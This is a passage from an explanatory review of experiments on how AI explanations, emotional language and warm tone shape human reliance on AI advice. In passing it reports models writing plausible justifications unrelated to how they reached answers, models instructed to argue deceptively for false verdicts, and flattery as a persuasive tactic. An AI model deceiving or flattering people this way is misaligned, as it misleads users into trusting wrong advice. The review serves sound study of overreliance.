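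However, longer answers do not always increase reliance. Links to sources also lengthened Theta's answers and made people more confident in their final answers, but when the answers had no explanation, the links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Readers of the unlabelled British legal advice also preferred the shorter answers. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the three kinds of explanation were similar in average length and reading difficulty, so length cannot easily explain why reliance fell back in the extreme group.

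An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by adding text that looks like an explanation but gives no real reasons, much as a medical trial uses a placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. In another of its five tasks, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when the judges saw an explanation. But the judges were language models, which are a doubtful substitute for human readers, so the same test with people would be much more informative.

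The effect of fluent wording is easier to separate from the effect of the reasons given when two explanations draw on the same material. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn standard explanations of an AI's predictions, such as lists of how much each factor contributed, into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in at least 90% of cases and often understood the AI better, but they did not agree with its decisions any more often. Apparently, people can find an explanation much better without acting on it. The stories may also have added connections that were missing from the lists, so the two may have differed in more than wording.

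The extreme explanations in the newer experiment also suggest that writing can be too forceful, since people may become suspicious of prose that is obviously trying to persuade them. But GPT-4o added exaggeration, flattery and bad arguments to these explanations along with the persuasive language, so we cannot tell from comparing them with the neutral ones whether good prose raises reliance.

Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to the reasons themselves. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = .002). They agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation about 73% of the time. If the extra reliance came only from the presence of text, contradictions should have made no difference.

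But Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions on purpose, and they occurred in only three questions. The wrong answers to those questions may have been less plausible to begin with. A better test would show some people a consistent explanation for a wrong answer and others an inconsistent explanation for the same answer. Even if the effect is real, it may be smaller for long or technical texts, where contradictions are harder to notice.

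Readers may also misunderstand what an explanation is. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud believed that ChatGPT's responses showed, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, disagreed. A model can write a plausible argument for an answer even if the argument played no part in producing it, as the explanations for Theta's wrong answers show. A reader who takes the argument as a record of careful reasoning has a mistaken reason to trust it.

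Someone can also instruct a model to argue for a falsehood. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in research on misinformation. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, deceptive explanations can persuade people more than either accurate explanations or no explanation. This is evidence about persuasion, not reliance. Deceptive explanations may persuade more because they can use whatever sounds best, while honest ones have to stick to the facts. If so, the reasons a model gives matter a great deal even when they are false, and a model that argues for a wrong verdict is more dangerous than one that only states it.

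### Recommendations to reject a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied real decisions rather than inconsequential tasks with trivia questions or old census records. The setting was MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The researchers had 72 experts and 156 other evaluators do the early screening of 48 proposals to its 2024 challenge on global health equity, deciding which were good enough to go on to the next round.

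Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and that recommendation with a written rationale. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports 3,002 decisions in total.

Evaluators who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who had none. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds, meaning facts an evaluator could verify. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, meaning matters of opinion, evaluators followed it 12 points more often with a rationale than without one. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

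The 12 points are not necessarily overreliance, because there is no definite right answer to whether an idea is original, and evaluators may have learned something useful from the rationale. A newer version of the work judges the quality of the decisions against those of an independent expert panel, according to the trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). By this standard, bare recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators followed them more.

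The harm was mostly in the rejections. Wright reports that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have passed, and to overrule the AI less often when it was wrong. In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues had been more cautious, writing only that rationales may increase the rejection of unconventional ideas with high potential. A panel can be wrong about which ideas will succeed, so these rejections are disagreements with experts rather than proven mistakes.

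Wrongly rejecting a good proposal is an easy error to overlook. If an evaluator passes a poor proposal, reviewers in the next round can still reject it, but a good proposal that fails the first round is not reviewed again. MIT Solve mentions this risk in its summary, but also reports that AI assistance brought evaluators, especially novices, closer to expert opinion. The summary does not separate bare recommendations from those with rationales, so it does not contradict the finding that only the bare ones helped.

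### When readers can check the reasons

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments made the AI's reasoning hard to check. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Vasconcelos discusses an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which examining the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task. Vasconcelos was not surprised that people just accepted the AI's decision, and argues that they are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

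This is a good objection to the experiment on incomes and school results. A student with no failed classes and few absences may still fail, so the explanation could make the prediction seem more reasonable but gave participants no way to verify it, however carefully they read. People without medical training face a similar difficulty when judging skin lesions. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and laypeople made diagnoses from images with various kinds of AI help, and reports that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

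The proposal experiment fits the objection quite well. The rationale increased compliance on matters of opinion, where evaluators had little to check it against, but not on matters of fact. Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse activity and found that evaluators who clicked more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. This is only a correlation, and evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

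One of Theta's contradictory explanations was easy to check. It included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Several participants noticed this and mentioned it afterwards. But across the three contradictory explanations, people still agreed with the wrong answer about 70% of the time, so being able to catch an error does not always stop people from accepting the answer.

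The sources show the same problem. They were real, mostly accurate and one click away, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people are probably more likely to click, so the difference may overstate how much the sources helped.

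## Emotional stories and emotional arguments

People often fail to check the explanations they are given, and an emotional story might make them check even less. They might also mistake the feeling it leaves for a reason. Psychologists have described several ways emotional content could change a decision, three of which are set out below, but they did so before anyone took advice from chatbots. There are few newer experiments with language models and other programs, and most of them measured ratings instead of decisions or did not deliberately vary emotional content.

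### Three ways a feeling could change a decision

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or worthwhile something is by the good or bad feeling it gives them. For example, in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. When the clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that he was 20% likely to do so, only 21% refused. The risk is the same, but "20 out of every 100 patients" makes it easier to picture violent people than a percentage does.

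If the same happens with advice from a model, a frightening sentence should make a risk feel larger even when the reader learns nothing new about its size. Readers would then be quicker to follow advice to take precautions and slower to follow advice to accept a risk. This should happen whether the advice is right or wrong, because the fear comes from the mental picture and not from the evidence. The effect should be small for questions without any risk or benefit, such as logic puzzles. Such influence is not always a mistake, and *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a house on fire, where fear is justified.

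Absorption in a story is another possible mechanism. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) call it transportation, a state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on the events of the story. In their first experiment, 97 people read about a girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs fitted the story. In another experiment, with 69 people, more absorbed readers found fewer passages that seemed false. These results are correlations, but in a later experiment with 258 people, reading instructions that reduced absorption also weakened the beliefs that fitted the story. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

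This predicts that people absorbed in a story will scrutinize a model's advice less. Someone caught up in the story of a man who cured his back pain with a certain stretch should notice fewer problems with the recommendation to try it. This should do harm mainly when the advice is wrong and has visible faults, since good advice has few faults to miss. But the story has to be long enough to absorb the reader, and a single sentence about "one user" who lost her photographs probably isn't.

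The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to many anonymous people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people five dollars for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of her story.

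This suggests that a model's advice should influence people more when it mentions one named victim than when it gives the number of victims, and that adding the number could remove much of that extra influence. However, the experiment measured generosity towards strangers, and most people ask chatbots about their own affairs. The effect also looks much smaller in later research. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between presenting an identifiable victim and helping, and Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no effect when they repeated one of the original experiments with about 1,000 people.

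### Emotional versions of bad arguments

Chen and colleagues tested whether emotional language makes bad arguments harder to recognize. They took short arguments from teaching materials, each containing a known fallacy, a fault in reasoning that leaves the conclusion unsupported. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them, which treats popularity as proof. Four language models then rewrote 200 such arguments to make them more emotional. A model extended the ferret argument with a one-sentence invitation to imagine the joy of watching the animals dart around.

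The models used three techniques. For imagery, they added a sentence describing a scene, and for storytelling, a sentence with a personal anecdote. For loaded words, they changed only the wording, for example from "don't like" to "hate". Chen and colleagues also tried vivid language, but dropped it before the experiment with readers because it often altered the reasoning in a preliminary test.

Three people judged each of the 200 original arguments and 800 rewritten versions. They labelled each one with one of five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5, and named the emotion they felt most strongly. The table gives the results, with convincingness in standard deviations above or below the average rating. The number of added words comes from the preliminary test, which used eight models.

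| Version | Words added | Fallacy identification (F1) | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Loaded words | 4.5 | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Imagery | 19.8 | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Storytelling | 24.5 | 0.468 | 0.096 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the arguments with a given fallacy readers labelled correctly, and how many of the arguments they gave that label contained the fallacy. Averaged over techniques and models, the score fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

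The drop was smaller on the simpler question of whether an argument contained any fallacy. Readers saw a fallacy in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. If we treat every argument as independent, the margin of error on this five-point difference is nearly five points, so the difference is barely statistically significant.

Because every argument in the experiment was fallacious, the results can't show whether emotional language made readers worse at telling sound arguments from faulty ones or just less willing to object to any emotional argument. Testing sound arguments with and without emotional language would have distinguished these explanations.

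### Why readers were hardly more convinced

Readers can recognize that an argument is weak without correctly naming its fallacy. Someone who labels a circular argument a false claim about causes lowers the F1 score, but may still think the argument is nonsense. Much of the 14.5% could consist of mistakes like this.

The small rise in convincingness is about what we would expect from the yes-or-no answers. When people saw no fallacy, they rated the argument about 0.9 standard deviations above average. They gave this answer about 13% of the time, so their other ratings must have been about 0.14 below average, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. If emotional language causes readers to miss the fallacy in another 5% of arguments, and each of these gains one standard deviation, the average rises by 0.05, close to the observed rise of 0.04. This calculation is rough because people may also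 overlook a fallacy when they already agree with the conclusion.

The arguments were also very poor. Their average rating was 1.67 out of 5, and 59% of ratings were the lowest possible. One argument claimed that people who dislike K-pop are racist, and emotional language was unlikely to make that convincing. The readers had also just studied definitions of the fallacies and taken a quiz on them, so they were looking for faults far more actively than someone who asks a chatbot about a mortgage. Emotional language could have a larger effect on convincingness when arguments are more plausible and readers less watchful, though the experiment does not show that it would.

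Readers were worse at identifying fallacies when the arguments used loaded words, but they found these versions no more convincing than the originals, and if anything slightly less. This fits better with the idea that the loaded words made the fallacies harder to identify than with the idea that emotional language simply persuades people.

### Could rewriting alone explain the drop?

Chen and colleagues compared texts that people had written with texts that models had rewritten to be emotional. They did not include neutral rewrites, so emotion and rewriting always changed together. Several of their results suggest that rewriting could account for much of the drop.

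Length is unlikely to be the cause, because readers did better, relative to the originals, on versions with more added words (a correlation of 0.62 between groups of versions). Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence usually leaves the faulty argument intact, while loaded words go into the argument itself and make the fault more diffuse. Since this explanation is about wording, neutral words in the same places might have a similar effect.

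Loaded words can also add a new fault to an argument. One of the rewritten arguments is that mobile phones should be banned because a man called John was texting before he drove off. In the emotional version, he texts "recklessly" and gets into his car "lazily". A reader might therefore choose the label "ad hominem", meaning an attack on a person, instead of the label for generalizing from one case. The scoring would count this as an error, even though the reader had noticed a real problem.

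Readers named an emotion in only 52% of their judgements, and those who did were not generally worse at identifying fallacies. The F1 score was 0.44 when they felt no emotion, 0.53 for enjoyment, 0.50 for anger, 0.34 for sadness and 0.28 for fear. The low scores for sadness and fear give some support to the idea that these two emotions interfere with reasoning. But readers reported their own emotions, and missing a fallacy may cause fear, since someone who doesn't see that a warning is baseless has more reason to be afraid. Chen and colleagues also compared 21 pairs of emotions, so one or two differences might look significant by chance.

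Telling a model to write emotionally can change other features of the text. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compares messages that models wrote when told to persuade by emotion or by reason, and reports that asking for emotion can increase the cognitive complexity of the language. A more complex text could make a fallacy harder to notice even if it stirred no emotion in readers. To separate the effect of emotion from that of complexity, researchers would need to have the same models rewrite the same arguments in neutral language, changing and adding about as many words.

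The mechanisms from older research don't fit the results especially well either. One added sentence is too short to absorb a reader in the way Green and Brock describe, and a ferret is a weak example of a victim. The affect heuristic is the best candidate, since a single loaded word can be enough to change how a reader feels. But it predicts that people will judge the conclusion differently, and their ratings of the arguments barely changed.

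### A warning about the user's mood

In *Humans in XAI*, Lammert, Richter and colleagues (2024) had 742 people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Floka, a virtual robot head with large round eyes, then recommended a level of risk based on each person's answers to a questionnaire. The participants chose again, and their second choice determined a payment of between 0.10 and 3.85 euros. Floka is not a language model, and its explanations followed fixed patterns.

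One group received no explanation beyond a note that the advice came from their personality profile. Four other groups each received a different kind:

- The transparent explanation listed every questionnaire answer behind the advice, with its effect.
- The guided explanation picked out three points from those answers.
- The authoritarian version gave no reason and declared that "Another decision is inappropriate!"
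- The emotional explanation told people whether their current mood was more negative or positive, warned that feelings can distort their view of risk, and asked them to reconsider.

Lammert and colleagues counted people as taking the advice if they changed their choice in the direction Floka recommended. They left out those who had chosen the recommended level from the start and kept it.

| Explanation | Took the advice |
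|---|---|
| Guided | 61.5% |
| Emotional | 60.6% |
| Transparent | 58.1% |
| Authoritarian | 57.9% |
| None | 50.7% |

The emotional explanation did about as well as the guided one and ten points better than none, but the groups were too small to be sure of this. Judging from the reported percentages, each of the two groups had about 130 people, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. Only the guided explanation had a detectable advantage over no explanation, and only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, education and the first choice. They had predicted that the emotional explanation would work better than the authoritarian one, but the difference was not significant.

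Among people who took the advice, those given no explanation ended up closer to the recommended level and reported more trust in Floka than those given an emotional explanation. Explanations may therefore have persuaded some doubtful people to move part of the way toward that level. This would raise the number who took the advice, but lower their average trust and leave them further from the recommended level on average.

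The experiment provides little evidence about emotional stories. Floka's emotional explanation contained no victim, no anecdote and no attempt to arouse feeling. Its message was that people should be wary of their feelings, which is nearly the opposite of an emotional appeal. It also contained a request to reconsider their choice, which alone could have led some to change it. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether any of the explanations increased overreliance.

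*Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a Paderborn University dissertation that includes the Floka experiment, examines whether the best explanation depends on the user's emotional state. In a second, similar experiment, emotionally aroused people gave more weight to advice with a guided or an emotional explanation than to advice with none. Calmer people gave more weight to advice without an explanation than to advice with a guided one. Whether participants' feelings were pleasant or unpleasant had no consistent effect.

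In a third experiment, Lammert made all the participants angry before they received advice. They too relied on it more when it came with a guided or an emotional explanation. Reliance was also higher among people who had first read an instruction to stay neutral and think analytically, and it appeared highest among those who received both the instruction and an explanation.

These results support the claim that aroused people respond well to explanations. They are weaker evidence for matching an explanation to the user's emotions, because a factual explanation that didn't mention feelings also increased reliance. In the second experiment, Lammert and colleagues measured arousal rather than inducing it, so aroused and calm people may have differed in other ways. The third experiment had no calm group, so it can't show that anger made a difference. As with Floka's first users, no participants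 received deliberately wrong advice.

### Persuasion without extra emotion

Emotional content may not explain why language models are persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two options per question and were paid for correct answers. While deciding, each chatted with either a person who earned money for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People followed the model about eight percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders.

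Liu and colleagues used a program to score how positive or negative the words in persuaders' messages were. People followed persuaders with more positive messages more often (p = .005 when the analysis also included length and confident wording). But the model's messages were not significantly more positive or negative than the human ones, so this feature cannot explain why the model did better. Liu and colleagues write that they found no significant effects of emotional content on persuasion, which is a broader claim than their analysis supports.

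Positive wording is also a poor measure of emotional content. A moving story about a drowned child and a dry report on falling profits would both score as negative, while a story that goes from grief to joy could score as neutral. Where positive wording is linked to success, it may be a result of that success rather than a cause, since persuaders probably write more cheerfully to someone who already agrees with them.

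The quiz also gave persuaders little opportunity to use emotion. One question was whether the first man to swim the English Channel was called Ederle, and a sad story would probably not help persuade anyone of an answer. Of the five features that Liu and colleagues examined together, only extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely" explained a significant part of the model's advantage, about 1.4 of the eight points. The analysis was exploratory, and such words may occur alongside other features that nobody measured.

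*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants in total, on topics that people feel strongly about, such as a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax. Messages from language models changed people's attitudes, and were more persuasive when readers thought the author had used facts, logical reasoning and a dispassionate voice. This suggests that models can persuade people on emotional subjects without sounding emotional. However, readers may credit an author with good logic because the message has persuaded them, and the experiments did not compare logical and emotional versions of the same message.

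Chen and Eger made that kind of comparison in an earlier study, using GPT-4o to add emotion to arguments or remove it. Chen and colleagues report that this made no difference to convincingness in more than half of the cases, and that in the rest, emotion was more likely to help than to hurt. The earlier study is probably the fairest test of emotional arguments so far, but it measured only ratings.

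### Decisions and ratings

The table shows what each of the main studies measured, and whether the researchers themselves varied the emotional content.

| Study | What people did | Emotional content | Wrong advice or arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Labelled fallacies and rated arguments | Varied, along with wording | All arguments were faulty |
| Lammert and colleagues | Made paid lottery choices | A warning about mood | No planted errors |
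| Lammert, later experiments | Made lottery choices | A warning about mood | No planted errors |
| Liu and colleagues | Gave paid quiz answers | Scored afterwards | Right and wrong answers |
| Bai and colleagues | Reported attitudes to policies | Not varied separately | No agreed right answer |

Only Liu and colleagues recorded decisions on both right and wrong advice, and they let the persuaders decide what emotional content to use. None of these studies gave some people a moving story and others a neutral one, then measured how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

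## Warm and empathetic tone

A chatbot can express emotion without telling a story, as in "Great question! I'm so sorry you're dealing with this." Such phrases give the reader no reason to accept the recommendation that follows. Few experiments have tested whether they change people's decisions, and the evidence that they do is weak. However, training a model to be warm can make its answers less accurate, so users of a warm chatbot may receive more bad advice even if its tone has no effect on them.

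### Different kinds of warmth

Researchers have made chatbots warm in different ways. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words throughout its answer, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa (2026) instructed a chatbot to address people as "you" and to show care through its choice of words. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a company's AI agent chats about the flu before helping a customer.

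These methods could affect users for different reasons, so an effect of one kind of warmth is poor evidence for an effect of another. Praise is a form of flattery, the tactic most often associated with success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Exclamation marks can make an answer sound more certain as well as friendlier, while small talk delays the advice. Caring words suggest that the advisor has understood the user's situation, which may be a fair reason to trust advice about a divorce but not an answer about the height of a mountain.

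Results also depend on the neutral chatbot used for comparison, because people already find ordinary chatbots fairly warm. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66. Oleksa's neutral chatbot wrote formally and avoided "I" and "you". Participants still rated it 4.37 for warmth, compared with 4.04 for the version meant to be warm, a difference that could be due to chance. Oleksa suggests that people now expect chatbots to be friendly and may not notice a slight increase.

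### Warmth when users can check the answer

Yazan and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept 199 after excluding those who seemed inattentive. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts with the help of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned each person the warm or the neutral version. The chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start, and it was right for three questions and wrong for the other three.

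The wrong answers were plausible. When asked which country had the most forest per person, the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has more than the correct answer, Suriname, but is a French territory, not a country. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers.

Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, click a button for a web search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the chatbot's answer before giving their own, so how often they agreed with it overstates how much they relied on it.

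When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one (p = .030). The table compares this effect with those of other variables in the same analysis, using the odds of agreement (the probability that someone agrees divided by the probability that they don't). Each coefficient is the logarithm of the factor in the last column, which multiplies the odds.

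| Difference | Coefficient | Odds of agreeing with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | 0.72 | multiplied by 2.1 |
| Trust in chatbots higher by one standard deviation | 0.71 | multiplied by 2.0 |
| Familiarity with the topic higher by one standard deviation | 0.42 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Confidence in own answer higher by one standard deviation | −0.29 | multiplied by 0.75 |
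| Question seems harder for the chatbot by one standard deviation | −1.87 | multiplied by 0.15 |

The coefficients imply that someone average in all these respects would agree with a wrong answer about 35% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 53% with the warm one. By a rough calculation, the average difference across all participants would be closer to ten percentage points, because people who almost always or almost never agree with a chatbot have little room to change.

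The table's effects for warmth and trust are similar in size but not directly comparable. The warmth row compares the experiment's two extremes, the warm and neutral chatbots, while the trust row reflects a difference of one standard deviation (1.15 points on a seven-point scale), which is ordinary between people. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about four times the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as someone one standard deviation below. The same comparison for perceived difficulty gives a factor of about 42.

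Some of the apparent influence of difficulty may be reverse causation. Participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot after they had answered it, and people who had just caught a mistake would naturally say the question was hard. The researchers also measured trust at the end, so if warmth raised people's trust, the analysis would attribute part of warmth's effect to trust.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth produced a statistically significant increase in agreement with wrong answers. But the coefficient for right answers was almost the same, at 0.66 (p = .057). Warmth seems to have raised agreement whether or not the chatbot was right, much as explanations did in earlier experiments. There is no sign that it made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

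The effect is uncertain, with a margin of error running from a 1.1-fold to a 3.9-fold increase in the odds. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, which doubled the amount of data, the effect of warmth was smaller and not significant (p = .077). Of their eight main analyses that included warmth, only the one on agreement with wrong answers gave a significant result. But they had excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. If the warm chatbot produced more such people, the experiment understates the effect of warmth.

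Warmth did not detectably affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened one. People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. Warmth also did not significantly change how many questions people got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

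Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people without their noticing, by swaying their decisions when sources disagree. As support, they note that only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven counted it against the chatbot, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But people would also not mention warmth if it had hardly affected them, so the lack of mentions is weak evidence of how it works.

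### Warm advice on moral dilemmas

Oleksa measured reliance more directly by recording people's judgements before and after the advice. In this student thesis, 108 participants considered four dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss and mentor for misstating expenses. They answered on a slider from 0 (stay silent) to 100 (report it). A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then argued for a position about 15 to 20 points away from theirs, and they could discuss it with the chatbot before answering again.

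The chatbot wrote in a neutral style, a warm style, or a style that used "we" and "us" to present the dilemma as a problem it and the user faced together. The average weight of advice was 0.259 for the warm style, 0.194 for the neutral style and 0.141 for the "we" style, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = .254).

With about 36 people per style, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in weight of advice between the warm and neutral chatbots, calculated from the reported averages, runs from about −0.08 to 0.21, so warmth could have doubled the weight of advice or slightly reduced it. The thesis is also a weak test of how people respond when they notice a warm tone, because participants did not find the warm version any warmer.

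People who used the warm chatbot talked to it more, with a median of three turns compared with one for each of the other styles. But those who talked longer did not follow the advice more. A friendly manner may keep people chatting without persuading them, which would make conversation length a poor measure of a chatbot's influence.

Among participants who were less sure of their first answer, the weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (d = 0.74, p = .031). This is plausible because uncertain people have less reason to resist advice. However, it was one of about sixteen comparisons Oleksa made after the main analysis, and it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gap between the warm and neutral chatbots also came almost entirely from the accountant dilemma. Oleksa had to exclude 31% of the answers to that dilemma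 because participants had already chosen the end of the scale that the chatbot would have recommended.

A pilot study with 12 people suggests that a pleasant tone can backfire when the chatbot does not compromise. Participants moved away from the advice in about 27% of cases. One felt that the chatbot tried to be agreeable but never changed its own figure, so the user had to do all the compromising. People may expect an advisor that sounds cooperative to compromise too. Oleksa then allowed the chatbot to concede up to five points if someone raised a new consideration.

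Earlier research does not consistently favour a friendly style either. According to Oleksa, a study by Hashemi found that people accepted advice more often when it was worded formally, apparently because they found the wording polite. Politeness and warmth often go together, but formal language can be polite without being warm.

### Small talk before the service

Dharmaputri and colleagues found that relational talk, meaning social conversation added to a business exchange, made people less satisfied with a company's AI agent. In four online experiments with about 400 people each, participants read a scripted chat and imagined being the customer. In the first two experiments, the customer asked why a parcel had not arrived. One version of the agent looked into it straight away, while the other first asked about the customer's health and talked about the flu.

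In the first experiment, participants rated their satisfaction at 4.91 out of 7 with the small talk and 5.79 without it (d = −0.62). In the second, the ratings were 5.27 and 5.90 (d = −0.47), and participants found the chatty agent more surprising and more awkward. The researchers argue that people expect an AI agent to get on with its task and feel uncomfortable when it doesn't.

In the third experiment, participants earned ten points, supposedly worth 20 cents each, and could give any number of them to the AI agent, believing that this might influence its development. On average, they gave 5.40 points to the chatty agent and 6.03 to the other one, a small difference (d = −0.21). The researchers report p = .022, which seems to come from a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test gives about .04.

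The chatty script differed from the plain one in more than warmth. The customer had to get through six exchanges about the flu before the agent asked how it could help, and some of the agent's remarks were rather alarming, such as a warning that just sharing a space with a sick person could be risky. Participants may have disliked the delay or the lecture, and a friendly sentence at the start of a useful answer would cause neither problem.

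Satisfaction was higher when small talk fitted the customer's purpose. For example, an agent in an online shop for coffee machines might ask what kind of coffee the customer likes. In the fourth experiment, satisfaction was 4.92 with relevant small talk and 3.69 with irrelevant small talk (d = 0.74). But a relevant question can also help the agent give better advice, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also had no group without small talk, so it does not show that relevant small talk is better than none.

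None of the four experiments measured whether people followed advice. The agent's answer about the parcel gave the customer nothing to decide. Less satisfied customers might use the agent less often but still accept what it tells them.

### Why ratings of empathy do not measure reliance

People often rate texts by language models as more empathetic than texts by people. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had thought most likely to be written by a person. After exclusions, the first experiment had 641 participants and the second had 500.

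Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they would be satisfied with the advice and that its author showed each of three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy means sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy means wanting to help. The table shows the average ratings from the first experiment.

| Rating | Human-written advice | GPT-4's advice |
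|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.92 | 4.23 |

Ratings of emotional empathy did not differ significantly between advice from people and advice from GPT-4. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and participants rated overall quality at 3.46 for people and 4.05 for GPT-4. Labels affected ratings less than the texts did. They had no significant effect on quality ratings in the first experiment, but in the second, participants rated advice labelled as human 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI 3.60.

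Participants rated advice meant for somebody else's break-up. They made no decision and had no relationship of their own at stake, so these results don't show that people would follow the model's advice more often.

The experiments also cannot show that empathy made the advice seem better, because Festor and colleagues varied who wrote the text, and GPT-4's advice may have been clearer or more practical as well as warmer. No one had established which advice was right, either.

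Other research shows that people can view a warm chatbot more favorably without getting better advice from it or being more willing to use it. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial advisor more even though its advice was worse. They also cite a 2024 study in which a warmer style made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept them.

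### Warm models make more mistakes

Researchers studying readers can have a warm chatbot and a neutral one give the same answers. But developers usually make a chatbot warm by changing the underlying model, which can also change what it recommends. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested for this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, using five models that included OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

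They collected 3,667 messages and replies from real conversations with language models and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them further on these replies so that they would write in that style. The models became warmer, as measured by how much more likely a text is to follow the words "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

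The models also became less accurate after the warmth training. The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

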